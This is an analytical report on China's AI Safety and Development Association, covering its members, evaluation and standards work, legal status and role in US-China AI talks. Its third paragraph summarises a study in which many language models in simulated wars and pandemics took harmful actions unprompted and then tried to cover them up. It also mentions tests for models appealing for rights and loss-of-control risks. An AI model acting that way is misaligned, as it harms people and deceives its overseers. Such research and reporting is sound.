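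CAICT runs a testing platform called Fangsheng. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the platform checks for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One part apparently tests whether a model appeals for rights, which is relevant to the fear that AI systems might escape human control.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory seems to be the strongest evaluator among the members. In July 2025 it worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks, and the two then used it to analyse Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory also used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. AI Frontiers considered this a significant step but judged that Chinese work on evaluation was still far less developed than American and British work.

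A year later the laboratory's reputation had grown. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo describes it as perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier systems. He also points out a conflict of interest, because the laboratory develops models itself and would be judging its competitors. There is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to another developer's model before release.

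Members publish safety research under their own names. The newsletter in which Concordia AI covered the association's launch also summarized *Nuclear Deployed*, a paper with contributors from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The researchers ran 12 leading language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions without malicious instructions and then tried to cover them up, and models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Xu Wei, one of the paper's senior authors, is listed as an expert by the association, but Concordia AI credits the paper to the researchers' institutions, not to CnAISDA.

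No analyst connects the safety research at Peking University with the association.

**Standards.** TC260, a committee of the national standards organisation and China's most important body for AI safety standards, is not a member. IAPS recommended it as the counterpart for this subject in October 2024. Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, introduces a system for grading risks and covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Asia Society considers the framework the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks.

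CnAISDA's members contribute to standards in other ways. CAICT supports the industry ministry's technical work, and Triolo credits Tsinghua with developing "safety capability maturity models". But at the association's July 2026 event, a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented the model of that name. The two members may be working on it together, or Triolo may have credited the wrong one.

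International exchange is the only function that analysts clearly attribute to the association itself. AI Frontiers calls CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Singer and colleagues think a single point of contact could be useful to foreign governments even if it adds no new expertise.

The best-documented technical cooperation with a foreign government was through a member, BAAI, which worked with Singapore on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Such work became harder for Americans in March 2025, when the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage such contact.

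IAPS named five promising Chinese counterparts across all these functions: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, TC260, Tsinghua's I-AIIG and BAAI. All but TC260 later joined CnAISDA, directly or through their university. Peking University also joined, though IAPS had not named it.

### Whether the association has begun to do more

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reported on CnAISDA's closed session at WAIC in July 2026. It wrote that the association would "continue" to advance research on evaluating frontier AI, and would promote safety standards and international dialogue. Taken literally, "continue" means that CnAISDA was already doing such research, contrary to what Singer and colleagues had found a year earlier.

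The rest of the report gives little support for that reading. It does not identify a model the association had tested, a result it had published or a team that would do the work, and it credits Tsinghua with the evaluations that Andrew Yao presented. The event is good evidence that evaluation and standards have moved up the association's agenda, but not that the association has acquired the means to carry out evaluations or develop standards by itself.

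Triolo, who attended the conference, argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He sees a division of labour emerging, in which Shanghai builds the technical evaluation tools while Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's Beijing-AISI work out which risks to evaluate and why. He gives Peking University no role in this division. His account is compatible with the earlier verdict because he is describing a wider group of organisations, including non-members such as TC260 and Beijing-AISI. He also says that China has yet to combine their strengths into a trusted national capability for independent evaluation.

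His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin left the same conference less impressed. Graylin's contacts told him that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance, and that regulators still care mainly about controlling information. He found that loss of control over AI was gaining attention at some safety institutions but largely absent from the developers' priorities. If he is right, better evaluators will achieve little unless someone requires the companies to listen to them.

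### Tsinghua, the government and the missing budget

Singer and colleagues call Tsinghua the association's intellectual and organisational nucleus. They point to its strong representation among the listed experts, particularly those who have publicly worried about catastrophic risks. They also explain its role more broadly, saying that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the country's leaders and that Tsinghua combines elite science and engineering with long-standing international partnerships.

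The evidence for Tsinghua's central position is strong, and later events have strengthened it. Prestige, foreign partners and access to policymakers are a less convincing explanation for that position, since Peking University has them too. The particular people probably matter more: Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying all work at Tsinghua, and Singer and colleagues suggest that these three could form part of a secretariat if the association created one.

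In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. AI Frontiers reported the same lack of staff and money in October 2025. The website still had no Chinese version, which suggests that it was meant mainly for foreigners. None of the 2026 analyses reports checking again, so the association may have acquired some of these things since.

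The association's legal status is unclear. DigiChina saw no clear sign that it was a government office, although some members belong to ministries and all are subject to state supervision. Huo Fupeng's speech at WAIC in 2025 confirmed that the government supported it but did not establish who was in charge. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy written after the Beijing summit of May 2026, Sheehan reports that he and others "were told" the association is under the National Development and Reform Commission, though not formally part of the government.

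This is the most direct evidence yet for a connection that Singer and colleagues had only suspected, but it is second-hand. Sheehan does not explain what being "under" the commission involves. It could range from receiving regular instructions to having an official who takes an occasional interest.

### Did a network avoid picking a winner?

Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spared the government from choosing one champion among rival institutions and left the Communist Party free to decide later who should do what. They infer this motive from the association's design and do not quote any official confirming it.

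Sheehan's account gives the idea some support. He was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed for ownership of the new institute in the second half of 2024, before the government settled on an association of existing organisations. But this contest was between government departments, and the argument is mainly about research institutions. The contest also had a winner if the association does come under the National Development and Reform Commission.

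The government also only partly avoided picking a winner among the institutions. It gave Tsinghua by far the most prominent place. It also left out the rival safety bodies in Beijing and Shanghai, which it would presumably have included if it had wanted to disappoint nobody.

Haste may have mattered just as much. According to Sheehan, foreign experts had told China that it would need a safety institute to be considered for an invitation to the international network's first meeting in November 2024. China missed that meeting, but the Paris summit was only three months later, and existing institutions can form a network much faster than a government can build an agency. Triolo offers a third explanation, compatible with the other two, that Beijing often governs strategic technologies through overlapping institutions, as it does with semiconductors and biotechnology.

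The argument about winners would also help explain Peking University's membership. If the organisers wanted to avoid slighting important institutions, they had reason to include such a prominent university even if they had no work for it. This is speculation, and they may simply have wanted its expertise.

### The Canadian, French and British models

CnAISDA is a network, like the Canadian, French and Indian institutes, whereas the British institute is a single new organisation within the state. It resembles the other networks mostly in structure. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be difficult to control. CnAISDA's founding initiative did address catastrophic risks, so its subject is closer to that of the original British institute. CnAISDA's founders also described the work of safety institutes as evaluation,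 research and standard-setting, which largely matches the three functions Britain gave its own institute.

Canada and France, whose safety institutes are also structured as networks, both belong to the international network of safety institutes, so this structure does not by itself keep a country out. A lack of authority may be a bigger handicap for CnAISDA. A foreign government that wants to agree on a common test needs to know whether its counterpart can carry out the test and whether anyone in the counterpart's country will act on the result. CnAISDA's ability to carry out a test depends on its individual members, and it is unclear whether anyone in China would act on the result.

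### Unexpected members and omissions

Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member. It provides research and technical services to the government, does some work for the military industry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Little of this work relates specifically to AI. They suggest that CCID might give the China AI Safety and Development Association administrative support, as it seems to do for industry groups, or represent the interests of AI development against those of safety.

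Outside analysts asked what CCID contributes because this isn't obvious from its record. They asked only which unit of Peking University takes part, perhaps because the university's research makes its membership seem natural.

DigiChina found the absence of Beijing-AISI more striking. The omission looks stranger in light of the later finding by Singer and colleagues that Beijing-AISI appears to evaluate the safety of Chinese models, which is the core work of a safety institute. Several of the association's members have no known testing programme. Beijing-AISI is not isolated, however. Its leader, Zeng Yi, is one of CnAISDA's listed experts, and Triolo saw researchers associated with the institute at the same discussions as the association in 2026.

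### The dialogue between the United States and China

Who can speak for China on AI safety became a more urgent question in May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. The following month, the Asia Society argued that both countries suffer from an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test frontier models lack power and the officials with power cannot test them. In China, authority is spread over bodies including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planners and the security services, and none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

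CnAISDA does not fill this gap. The Asia Society says that CnAISDA seems to have good relations with leading Chinese developers, but that its testers work less closely with them than their American counterparts do with American companies. Another complication is that CnAISDA's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government agency, while CnAISDA is not. The Asia Society thinks the dialogue could force China to concentrate testing in "a smaller and empowered subset" of CnAISDA's members, and would welcome this.

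The briefing lists six CnAISDA members, omitting Peking University and the Institute of Automation. The omission doesn't indicate that either had left, because the briefing uses the word "include" to introduce the six, and Tsinghua's account of the July event still listed all eight.

Sheehan sees the association as less useful. He recommends that American officials discuss mandatory testing with China's internet regulator, and suggests the National Development and Reform Commission as a logical choice to lead the Chinese delegation. In a short passage and a footnote on CnAISDA, he doubts that it is really equivalent to the British or American institute and finds it unclear whether it has any power beyond that of its members. The Asia Society agrees that the experts lack negotiating authority, but considers them the most likely source of the technical knowledge and trust that officials will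 need. Americans could follow both pieces of advice by negotiating with the ministries and consulting the experts.

Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* also covers the dialogue but does not mention the association. It collects views from Tsinghua, Fudan University and two government-linked research institutions, but none from Peking University. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, which would suit several CnAISDA members.

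The two governments then held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's visit to Washington in September they also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled another round of talks for November. Neither report mentions CnAISDA or any other expert body. If the talks eventually lead Beijing to give a few CnAISDA members real authority over testing, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT would be the obvious candidates. Peking University would first need a much clearer role in evaluation than any analyst has found so far.
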